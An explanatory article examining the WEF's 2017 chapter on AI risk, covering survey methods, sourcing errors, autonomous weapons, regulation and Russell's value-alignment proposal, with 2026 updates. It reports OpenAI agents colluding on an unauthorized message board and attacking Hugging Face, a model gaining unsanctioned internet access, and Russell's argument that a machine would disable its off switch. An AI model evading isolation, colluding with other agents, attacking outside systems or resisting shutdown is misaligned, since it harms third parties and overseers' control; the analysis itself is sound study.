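# "Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence" in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2017

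## How the chapter was made: the report, the survey and the sources

"Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence" is a four-page chapter in *The Global Risks Report 2017*, published by the World Economic Forum. Klaus Schwab founded the Forum, a foundation near Geneva, in 1971. It is best known for the meeting of business and political leaders it holds each January in Davos. It has published a Global Risks Report every year since 2006. The report's editors define a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could significantly harm several countries or industries within ten years. The Forum released the 2017 edition, the twelfth, on 11 January, a few days before that year's Davos meeting.

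Most of the 2017 edition is about politics and economics. Its contributors wrote just after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, and Parts 1 and 2 deal with inequality, polarization, the state of Western democracy and the strain on pensions and welfare. Part 3 covers technology and is organized around the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's name for the current wave of digital, biological and physical technologies. Chapter 3.1 looks at twelve emerging technologies and the difficulty of governing them. Chapter 3.2 covers AI, and chapter 3.3, by Jim Hall of the University of Oxford, covers power, water and communications networks. Among the 30 global risks the Forum ranked that year, AI appeared only as an example, alongside geoengineering and synthetic biology, in the description of a broader risk called "adverse consequences of technological advances".

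Zurich Insurance Group and Marsh & McLennan Companies, an insurance broker and consultancy, supported the edition as "Strategic Partners". Each had an executive on the steering board, and their employees wrote the chapter on social protection, but not the one on AI. The National University of Singapore, the Oxford Martin School and a risk centre at the Wharton School gave academic advice. The advisory board's 24 members included Al Gore and Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, but no AI researchers.

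Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, both on the Forum's staff, wrote chapters 3.1 and 3.2. (One circulating copy of the report misspells Davis's name as "Davies" in the byline.) Davis was a commercial lawyer before he joined the Forum in 2006, and he co-edited its 2011 risk report, according to the World Economic Forum's biography *Nicholas Davis*. He was the Forum's Head of Society and Innovation from 2015 to 2019 and later co-wrote a book about the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Schwab, according to Saïd Business School's profile *Nicholas Davis*. Philbeck led the Forum's project on the same subject in 2017, according to Webit's speaker page *Thomas Philbeck*. His academic field was the philosophy of technology, and his publications include work on transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, according to the Journal of International Affairs' *Thomas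 Philbeck*. That interest probably explains why such a short chapter covers brain implants and enhanced humans.

Two outside specialists each contributed a box. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote about autonomous weapons. He also contributed to the Forum's workshops and discussions on global risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objective match what people really want.

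Davis and Philbeck begin the main text with investment in AI (AI start-ups raised US$2.4 billion in venture capital in 2015) and its uses in medicine and business. They then discuss software errors, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and surveillance. Next, they ask whether anyone can govern a technology that has developed with almost no regulation, and they consider machines that might equal or surpass human intelligence. They end by calling superintelligence "only a theoretical threat" for now and urging readers to keep working on how to trust systems that will make decisions for them.

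### The survey of twelve technologies

Each edition draws on the Global Risks Perception Survey, a questionnaire for the Forum's contacts in business, government, universities and civil society. In 2016 it ran from 7 September to 15 October, and members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, also took part. The Forum received 989 responses and discarded those less than half complete, which left 745.

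About 47% of those 745 people worked in business. The business share was about 56% among those who named a sector, since 119 did not. About 36% gave economics as their field of expertise and 16% gave technology. Europe accounted for 31% of the sample and North America for 14%.

That year, for the first time, the survey included a set of questions on emerging technologies. For each of twelve technologies, respondents rated how likely it was to bring significant benefits within ten years, how likely it was to have severe negative consequences in the same period, and how confident they were in their answers. The first two ratings ran from 1 to 7, and each number stood for a range of probability. On the survey's likelihood scale, 1 meant less than 5% and 7 meant more than 95%. Forum staff took a simple average for each technology, leaving out anyone who had answered only one of the two likelihood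 questions.

Across all twelve technologies, the average score was 5.6 for benefits, which corresponds to a likelihood between 55% and 75%, and 3.8 for negative consequences, or between 25% and 45%. No technology had a higher average for harm than for benefit. AI and robotics, which formed a single entry, scored above average on both, as did biotechnologies and new computing technologies. According to the World Economic Forum's web article *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*, AI and robotics had the highest score for negative consequences. Respondents also put them first among the technologies likely to worsen economic, geopolitical and technological risks.

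Another question asked respondents to pick the three technologies most in need of better governance. More than 40% picked AI and robotics, and more than 40% picked biotechnologies. Both results are clearly above the 25% that each technology would have got from random picks, though a majority of respondents left AI out of their three. The World Economic Forum (2016) led with this result in a press release from Dubai on 12 November 2016, two months before the report. In the release, John Drzik of Marsh, one of the sponsors' two executives on the steering board, said that advances in AI had shown existing controls to be "at best inadequate". The release gives the number of people surveyed as "nearly 900", which matches neither 989 nor 745.

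These numbers measure what a well-connected group of people, most of them not technologists, thought likely in the autumn of 2016. They aren't based on data about accidents, losses or the abilities of AI systems. Forum staff describe an oddity in the answers in the World Economic Forum's *Do you understand the risks of technological progress?* Respondents expected geoengineering and networked sensors to do about as much harm as AI and biotechnologies, and to bring less benefit, but rated their need for governance far lower.

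One possible explanation is that respondents asked for rules on the technologies they had read most about. Davis and Philbeck report that respondents tended to be least sure of their own judgement about the technologies that combined high risk with low benefit, such as geoengineering and sensors. They also report that major news outlets ran a growing number of stories between 2013 and 2016 on whether people should fear AI. The survey cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the 40% as a measure of danger.

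The survey also has no figure for AI alone, because of how its list of technologies was divided. AI and robotics shared one entry, which covered any machine that could do a person's work, whether the work required thought or dexterity. Somebody worried about warehouse jobs and somebody worried about superintelligence would therefore have chosen the same entry. Neural-network processing, the kind of computing behind much of modern AI, was listed under "new computing technologies".

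The survey also played a smaller part in the making of the AI chapter than its place in the report suggests. The executive summary introduces the chapter directly after the survey's result on governance, as if that result had led to the chapter, but Davis and Philbeck do not use the survey anywhere in chapter 3.2. At least some of their research came before the result, since one of their endnotes refers to a conversation with Aldo Faisal, a neurotechnology researcher at Imperial College London, on 29 September 2016, when the survey was still open.

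### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Readers of the chapter need three terms. Narrow AI is built for specific problems, such as playing Go or keeping a car in its lane. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match human ability across most intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would far exceed it. All three terms are defined by what the machine can do, regardless of what, if anything, it experiences.

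Davis and Philbeck draw roughly the same distinctions, but their wording confuses awareness with ability. They describe AGI as "the equivalent of human-level awareness", but a system could do every office job in the world without being aware of anything. The endnote to the passage cites *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence by cognitive performance and explicitly leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. The confusion may come from the phrase "strong AI", which Davis and Philbeck treat as another name for AGI. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

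This mistake matters because a reader who takes awareness as the threshold will look for danger only once a machine becomes aware, whereas the problem in Russell's box requires just a capable machine with the wrong objective.

The abbreviation for narrow AI can also mislead readers. Davis and Philbeck call it "artificial specialized intelligence" and shorten that to ASI, which nearly everywhere else stands for artificial superintelligence. By "existing ASI systems" in their conclusion, they mean software such as stock-trading programs, but someone who reads that page first could easily think the Forum was saying that superintelligence already existed in 2017.

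The chapter is also inconsistent about the step from AGI to superintelligence. Early on, it mentions the fear that a superintelligence might pursue goals at odds with human survival, then says in the next sentence that such fears "relate to" AGI, as though the two were the same. Three pages later, it separates them and raises the possibility that an AGI might work out how to improve itself into a superintelligence. The later version is better because it makes clear that a further event has to happen between the two.

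### The endnotes

The chapter has 28 endnotes. Four cite books: Bostrom's, which appears three times; *Smarter than Us* (2014), Stuart Armstrong's short introduction to the dangers of machine intelligence; and *A Dangerous Master* (2015), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, on keeping technology under control. Five cite journals. Two of these cite an article on regulating AI by the lawyer Matthew Scherer in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, two cite a research agenda for safe and beneficial AI by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, and one cites a piece on cancer diagnosis.

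Eleven notes, the largest group, cite newspapers, magazines and technology websites. Four more cite company blogs or the news pages of institutions. One of these, a blog post from Sherpany, a seller of boardroom software, is the source for the statement that a venture capital firm had "appointed" an AI application to help with its financial decisions. The remaining four notes are to a bank's report on automation, a US government policy on automated vehicles, the conversation with Faisal, and a remark by Davis and Philbeck themselves on American regulation.

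The chapter's long-term argument is better sourced than its examples of what AI could already do. Bostrom, Scherer and Russell were serious sources for 2017, and a general reader could have followed the endnotes into the academic debate. Davis and Philbeck relied on journalists for the state of the technology, and no endnote cites a technical paper in machine learning. Three of their factual statements show how this weakened the chapter.

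The least important error is the date of an open letter on research priorities for AI. Davis and Philbeck say that leading entrepreneurs and scientists wrote it in late 2015, but it appeared in January of that year. Their endnote cites the accompanying research agenda, which *AI Magazine* printed in its Winter 2015 issue, and they probably took the date from there.

The chapter makes a worse error in its passage on merging brains with machines, where it credits scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with showing that "memories can be encoded in silicon". Its source is *Memory Implants* (2013), an MIT Technology Review article about Theodore Berger, who worked at the University of Southern California. The chapter seems to have taken the university's name from the magazine's title.

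The description also overstates the work. Berger's team recorded electrical signals in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form long-term memories, and built chips that transform signals as the living tissue does. In one experiment, the team taught rats which of two levers gave a treat, then drugged them so that they forgot. When the team sent the recorded pulses back into their brains, the rats chose correctly again. But the team had not yet tested its implants in people, and MIT Technology Review quotes Berger as saying, "We're not putting individual memories back into the brain." He hoped to restore the ability to form memories.

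In the third case, Davis and Philbeck accurately copied a number from an imprecise source. They write that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, increased the "power usage efficiency" of the data centres of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by 15%. Their endnote cites a Bloomberg article, also available as Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016). Smart Energy Decisions (2016) quotes a Bloomberg passage with almost the same wording, a "15 percent improvement in power usage efficiency".

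DeepMind's own account is more exact. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a test at a live data centre in which the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the overhead in power usage effectiveness (PUE) by 15%. PUE is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A perfect building would have a PUE of 1, and anything above 1 is overhead, such as cooling and electrical losses. A 15% cut in overhead therefore saves much less than 15% of the building's total energy.

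In a building with a PUE of 1.2, for every 100 units of energy the computers use, everything else uses 20. Cutting this overhead by 15% brings it down to 17 and the total from 120 to 117, a saving of 2.5%. If PUE itself had fallen by 15%, the total would have dropped to 102, leaving only 2 units of overhead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Bloomberg that power use had fallen by several percentage points, which is much closer to the 2.5% saving than to the 15% saving in the second case.

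## Near-term risks, autonomous weapons and the gap in regulation

Davis and Philbeck cite the data-centre savings as evidence that AI was already useful. They then turn to how the same kind of software could do harm. Their main worry about the systems of the time is that people may come to depend on software to make decisions without understanding how it reaches them.

"Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence" accepts that gradually removing human oversight can make work more efficient, and that some products, such as automated vehicles, cannot work otherwise. But it points out that the consequences of a mistake depend on where it happens. A mistaken line of code in a weapon or a navigation system can kill people, while a bug that freezes a phone application is a nuisance.

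That comparison holds for ordinary software, in which a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. In a system that has learned from data, the fault may lie in millions of numbers that were set during training rather than written by a programmer.

### Flash crashes and learned bias

The chapter's first example of unexpected effects is the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, when prices plunged and then rebounded within minutes or hours. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the first crash and reported in 2010 that an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about US$4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and traded them back and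 forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

The trading program involved in the 2010 crash was AI only in a loose sense. Its users could fully understand its one-sentence rule, but they failed to foresee how it would interact with other firms' programs. The crash therefore supports the claim that automated systems can have unexpected effects, but not the claim that nobody understands how they decide. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a better example of a system whose decisions are hard to understand, because its moves came from trained neural networks and puzzled even expert players. The two problems also need different remedies. Regulators responded to the crash with automatic pauses in trading, which work even if nobody can explain a particular program.

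Davis and Philbeck cover learned bias in one short paragraph. They write that machine-learning algorithms can develop biases from the data they analyse, and give two examples that are identified only in the endnotes. One is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist messages. The other is Google's image search, which showed many police photographs for "three black teenagers" and cheerful stock pictures for "three white teenagers".

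These failures had different causes. Twitter users set out to corrupt Tay, partly through a feature that made it repeat whatever they typed. The image search reflected the pictures and captions that people had put on the web, without any attack. A developer can prevent much of the first kind of failure by limiting what strangers can teach a system. To catch the second kind, somebody has to compare results across groups of people, even when the software is working as designed. Davis and Philbeck recommend "management protocols" for both but don't say what they should contain.

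### The sandbox and the internet

The chapter describes a conflict between making AI systems safe and making them useful. Some experts, Davis and Philbeck write, want AI to run in a "sandbox", an experimental space with no connection to outside systems. But many services are useful only because they are connected. The chapter's examples are ROSS, a legal assistant that searched online databases; IBM's Watson, which read electronic journals; and TextRunner, a program that extracted facts from web pages without supervision.

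TextRunner is a weaker example than it looks because it needed a large sample of the web but not a live connection. Its developers at the University of Washington reported in 2007 that they had run it on a fixed collection of nine million web pages. Nearly twenty years later, OpenAI used the same distinction between web data and live access.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. According to the Spanish-language summary *Investigación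 sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

The sandbox described in the 2017 chapter separates an AI system from the outside world. The July incident showed that developers also have to separate agents from each other, which Davis and Philbeck do not discuss.

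A second failure followed on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks, Kitson reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). The company's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI explained that internet access helps a model learn to browse but also gives a capable agent with the wrong goals a chance to affect systems outside the company's control. Anthropic, a rival developer, has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Kitson adds.

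A model can learn to browse from a stored copy, but a legal assistant working from one would miss yesterday's judgments. OpenAI says that complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes as the safeguard for the research stage. For models used inside the company, OpenAI relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and for released models it adds protections against misuse. The conflict that Davis and Philbeck noticed therefore remains when people put a system to work, which is the stage they were writing about.

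The same events bear on a question Davis and Philbeck take from the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, whether AI will be better at learning to attack computer systems or to defend them. OpenAI told its strongest models to try to break through its own barriers. They found real weaknesses, and the company sent fixes to several open-source projects, according to Kitson. The skill used to attack systems also helped defend them, because the defenders looked for weaknesses first. OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past its security, but it concedes that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

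### AlphaGo and the law of war

Jean-Marc Rickli's box in the World Economic Forum's report concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He writes that armed forces saw the potential of AI early and that serious investment had begun a few years before the report. As a sign of this, he cites a July 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. He calls it the board's first study on autonomy, but the board had published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012.

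Rickli's first argument draws on AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Demis Hassabis explained the program's strange moves by saying that it maximizes its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Rickli argues that a weapon with the same objective would not distinguish between a victory that killed one adversary and one that killed 1,000, and so would violate the principle of proportionality.

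Proportionality in the law of war does not protect adversaries in this way. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker expects. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count in that comparison, though other rules protect them in some circumstances, such as when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A separate rule requires a country's use of force in self-defence to be proportionate as a whole, but Rickli is describing a weapon's choice between ways of winning.

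With civilians in place of adversaries, his argument works. Suppose a weapon can follow one of two plans. Plan A wins with probability 0.80 and harms one civilian, and plan B wins with probability 0.81 and harms 1,000. A system that counts only wins will choose B, and so harm 999 more people for one extra percentage point. Now suppose its designers subtract a penalty, *p*, for each person harmed:

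Score of plan A = 0.80 − *p*

Score of plan B = 0.81 − 1,000*p*

Plan A scores higher when 999*p* is greater than 0.01, which happens when *p* is above about 0.00001. A certain win scores 1, so at that penalty one win would offset harm to about 100,000 people. If the designers valued civilians even slightly more than that, the system would choose A.

So the fault in Rickli's weapon is the objective its designers chose. A human commander who cared only about winning would also pick plan B. Ignoring the margin of victory isn't the real danger either. It made AlphaGo's play cautious, because the program would give up points it didn't need in return for a safer lead. A weapon that earned a higher score for a bigger victory could easily be more destructive than one scored only on whether it won.

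Choosing a better objective is still hard. With the penalty at 0.00001 per civilian, the system would rank a third plan above plan A if it had a 0.95 probability of winning and harmed 10,000 civilians, because it would score 0.95 minus 0.10, or 0.85. The law requires a judgement about each attack rather than a fixed weight per civilian, and a machine would have to estimate the military advantage and tell civilians from fighters before it could make that judgement. Designers could set an upper limit on harm and have the system choose the plan most likely to win within it, but someone would have to choose the limit. This is a military example of the difficulty of specifying human objectives, which Stuart Russell discusses in his box.

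### Swarms and deterrence

Rickli's second argument is that autonomous weapons could upset the balance between countries. He expects them to attack in swarms large enough to overwhelm defences. If defences no longer work, he argues, countries will stop relying on deterrence and try to strike first, which encourages arms races and escalation.

Suppose a defence has 50 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. About five of 50 attacking drones would get through, but so would about 255 of 300. Russia's mass drone attacks on Ukraine have relied on numbers in this way, mostly with drones flying to coordinates that people had set. Swarms therefore don't depend on autonomy, although it would help the drones coordinate when an enemy jams their radio links. Defenders can also build cheap interceptors in large numbers, so an advantage for the attacker may not last.

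The history in this argument is doubtful. Rickli writes that the strategic balance has given priority to defensive systems since 1945, but nuclear deterrence has rested mainly on the ability to retaliate, which is offensive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences partly to preserve that ability. Swarms would be most destabilizing if they could find and destroy the weapons that a country keeps for retaliation, because a government that feared losing those weapons would have a reason to use them early. Rickli's conclusion needs this premise instead, but he gives no evidence that swarms could do this.

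### The talks in Geneva

When Rickli wrote, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. He thought it might already be too late to prohibit the development of autonomous weapons, and he called an arms race very likely.

The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most of them supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year. But the members decide by consensus, so any government can block a text. On the last night, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30 in the morning, and the delegates agreed to "elaborate,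 by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its legal force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers the outcome a failure and blames both Russia and the United States. The account of the final night mentions only Russian objections, but Løvold reports that both countries had weakened the text earlier in the week. Supporters of the outcome could reply that governments now at least have a drafting task and a date. Twelve years of talks have produced no binding rule, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says armies are already using autonomous weapons technology in battle.

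Rickli was therefore right to expect slow diplomacy. His claim that it will be "too late to go back" once the first fully autonomous weapons are in use is less certain. Many countries banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after armies had laid them for decades, though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. The convention's history better supports his case for acting early, since its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had begun to use them.

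### Why AI fell between regulators

Davis and Philbeck say that AI had developed with almost no regulation outside the military. They explain part of the reason in the report's preceding chapter, which describes a dilemma common to new technologies. Rules should be stable enough for companies to invest and for the public to put early accidents in perspective. Self-driving cars, for instance, will cause some crashes, and people will be less likely to demand a ban if they trust the system of oversight. But rules must also change quickly, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly when technologies are combined. Overly strict rules can delay a technology's benefits, but so can a lack of rules, since investors avoid products that a government may later ban.

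AI is also difficult to regulate because it is a "general purpose technology", used in many fields that each have their own regulators. Machine learning for translation or internet search came under rules on data, industrial robots under international engineering standards, and household robots under product certification. None of these rules covered risks from machine learning itself. By contrast, the White House had issued a framework for biotechnology in 1986, and 196 countries had ratified the main international convention covering it. This difference gives some support to the survey's finding that AI needed better governance.

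"Almost no regulation" is a little too strong, even for January 2017. The European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016. From 2018, this law limited fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Davis and Philbeck do not mention it in the AI chapter, although it bears directly on their worry about decisions nobody understands.

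Davis and Philbeck give four reasons why AI research is hard to regulate in advance, all taken from Matthew Scherer's 2016 article. Developers need little visible infrastructure, and the people working on one system may live far apart. They may also combine parts that other people made at different times for different purposes, and outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works. Davis and Philbeck add that policy-makers may not understand the field, and that harmless components can become dangerous when combined.

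"Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence" leaves out Scherer's own solution, a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. This would give companies a reason to seek certification, so the agency would not have to find every developer.

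Davis and Philbeck suggest regulating the products in which AI works. Their example is a 116-page policy on automated vehicles that the US Department of Transportation issued in September 2016. It covers safety, control and testing without dealing with AI directly. The clear advantage of this approach is that a transport regulator knows what a car is for and what a crash looks like. But the approach applies only once there is a product. OpenAI's failures of July and September 2026 involved models under evaluation or in research, and no rule about cars, medical devices or consumer software would have covered them.

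### Rules for models

Legislators have since begun to regulate the most powerful models directly. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Training on this scale takes large data centres, so Scherer's point about invisible infrastructure no longer holds for the biggest developers, though it still applies to people who download a finished model and adapt it.

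OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 addresses both laws. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, when the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. A rule that applied only to products could not cover those internal models.

Two more US states have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

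The published frameworks are one answer to the dilemma between stable and adaptable rules, because the legal duty stays the same while the company revises the details, as OpenAI says it will. But each company writes much of the standard by which others will judge it, which is why the audits in Illinois matter. None of these laws settles the question Rickli raised. The EU's Act excludes AI systems used only for military purposes, and the state laws regulate companies that develop models, not the armies that might use them.

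## Superintelligence and Stuart Russell's proposal for value alignment

AGI did not exist when Davis and Philbeck wrote the chapter, and they report that predictions for its arrival range "from the 2030s to never". Because an AGI might improve itself into a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival, they conclude that it may be prudent, "or even morally obligatory", to think through feasible scenarios and ways to avoid the threat.

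### The argument and its sources

This argument holds even if AGI is unlikely, as long as there is a real chance that AGI will arrive, become a superintelligence and do great harm, and early work can reduce that chance at a reasonable cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, and early research would cut that by a tenth, to 0.9%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save eight million lives on average. If those numbers were right, most ethical views would support the research.

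The tenth is the hardest number to defend. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and even someone who accepts that the danger is possible can doubt that anybody could usefully work on it so early. Davis and Philbeck don't answer this objection, but Russell partly does in his box by describing a problem that researchers could start on at once.

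The main text gives little support for the other premises. The range "from the 2030s to never" has no endnote, although Davis and Philbeck elsewhere cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which reports surveys of experts. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Readers would have learned much more from those figures than from the range.

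The claim about self-improvement has no endnote either. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Bostrom adds that the rate of improvement equals the effort, weighted by its quality, divided by the difficulty of further progress. Progress therefore accelerates if a system gets better at research while the difficulty stays the same, but stays steady if the difficulty rises in step with the system's ability. Davis and Philbeck mention the possibility of self-improvement but don't discuss what it depends on.

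"Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence" attributes the fear about a superintelligence's goals to "some serious thinkers", and the nearest endnote cites Bostrom. He argues that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. Russell's box is the only part of the chapter that explains any of this.

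Instead, Davis and Philbeck spend three paragraphs on brain interfaces, human augmentation and new kinds of computer. They report that Japanese researchers had used electrical signals from the brain to predict a person's next syllable with up to 90% accuracy, and that a laboratory working on nuclear weapons security had bought IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip. They also suggest that people might reach superintelligence by augmenting themselves, and cite Bostrom's third chapter. But Bostrom discusses that route in his second chapter, where he doubts that brain implants will be widely used as enhancements any time soon. They also confuse two problems in this detour. An augmented person would start with human motives, while Russell's problem is how to give a machine suitable aims.

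### AI that speeds up AI research

The chapter's description of superintelligence as "only a theoretical threat" was accurate in January 2017, since nobody had built such a system. Nobody had built one by November 2026 either, but by then there was evidence on whether AI can help improve AI.

The most important evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

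The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR warned that progress might not have accelerated on work messier than the well-specified tasks that software can grade automatically, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders also can't check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

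A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some independent support. Participants had eight working hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and compared the two models with each other rather than with unaided work.

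Code output is weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation also depends on the newer code being as good and as concise as the old.

Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But METR compared the latest progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when companies were already releasing reasoning models, so the switch to these models can't easily explain a further doubling.

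Davis and Philbeck imagined an AGI that would improve itself. At Anthropic, the feedback began before AGI, with AI systems that help human researchers build the next model. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck in this process, though AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

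In Bostrom's terms, the effort going into improving AI has started to grow as AI becomes more capable, and METR found no sign that further improvement was getting harder fast enough to offset this. Self-improvement is therefore a much less speculative premise than it was in 2017. These findings do not show what goals a superintelligence would have, which is the subject of Russell's box.

### King Midas and the off switch

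Russell writes that few researchers believe machine intelligence has intrinsic limits, and even fewer want to impose any, so it is sensible to prepare for machines that exceed human abilities. The usual way to build an intelligent machine is to give it an objective and a way to work out how to achieve it. The danger is that people leave something out of the objective, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and was granted exactly that.

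The same mistake can occur in an ordinary appliance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each piece of dirt it cleans up. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, and a more capable robot would only find this strategy sooner.

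Russell presents switching the machine off as a possible remedy if it has the wrong objective. He credits the suggestion to Alan Turing, who spoke in 1951 of "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing, however, was talking about the humiliation of being surpassed by machines. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him more fully as saying that even if people could control machines in this way, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He also expected the danger to arrive, if at all, within the next thousand years, a remark that Russell replaces with an ellipsis.

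Russell doubts that switching off a superintelligent machine would work, because the machine would probably have protected its power supply already, even without any fear of death. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot do so while switched off, so a plan that includes disabling the switch is more likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective if the machine is capable enough to find such a plan.

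### A machine that is uncertain about its objective

Russell proposes having the machine maximize what people really want without telling it in advance what that is. The machine starts out uncertain and learns from what people do. Two technical papers from 2016, both by Russell and three colleagues, express this idea mathematically.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or CIRL, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The robot acts on the person's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that the person likes coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for them but doesn't want any itself.

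The paper also shows that people can do better by teaching a robot than by working efficiently while it watches. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this and had no other information would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own work, but the robot learns that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

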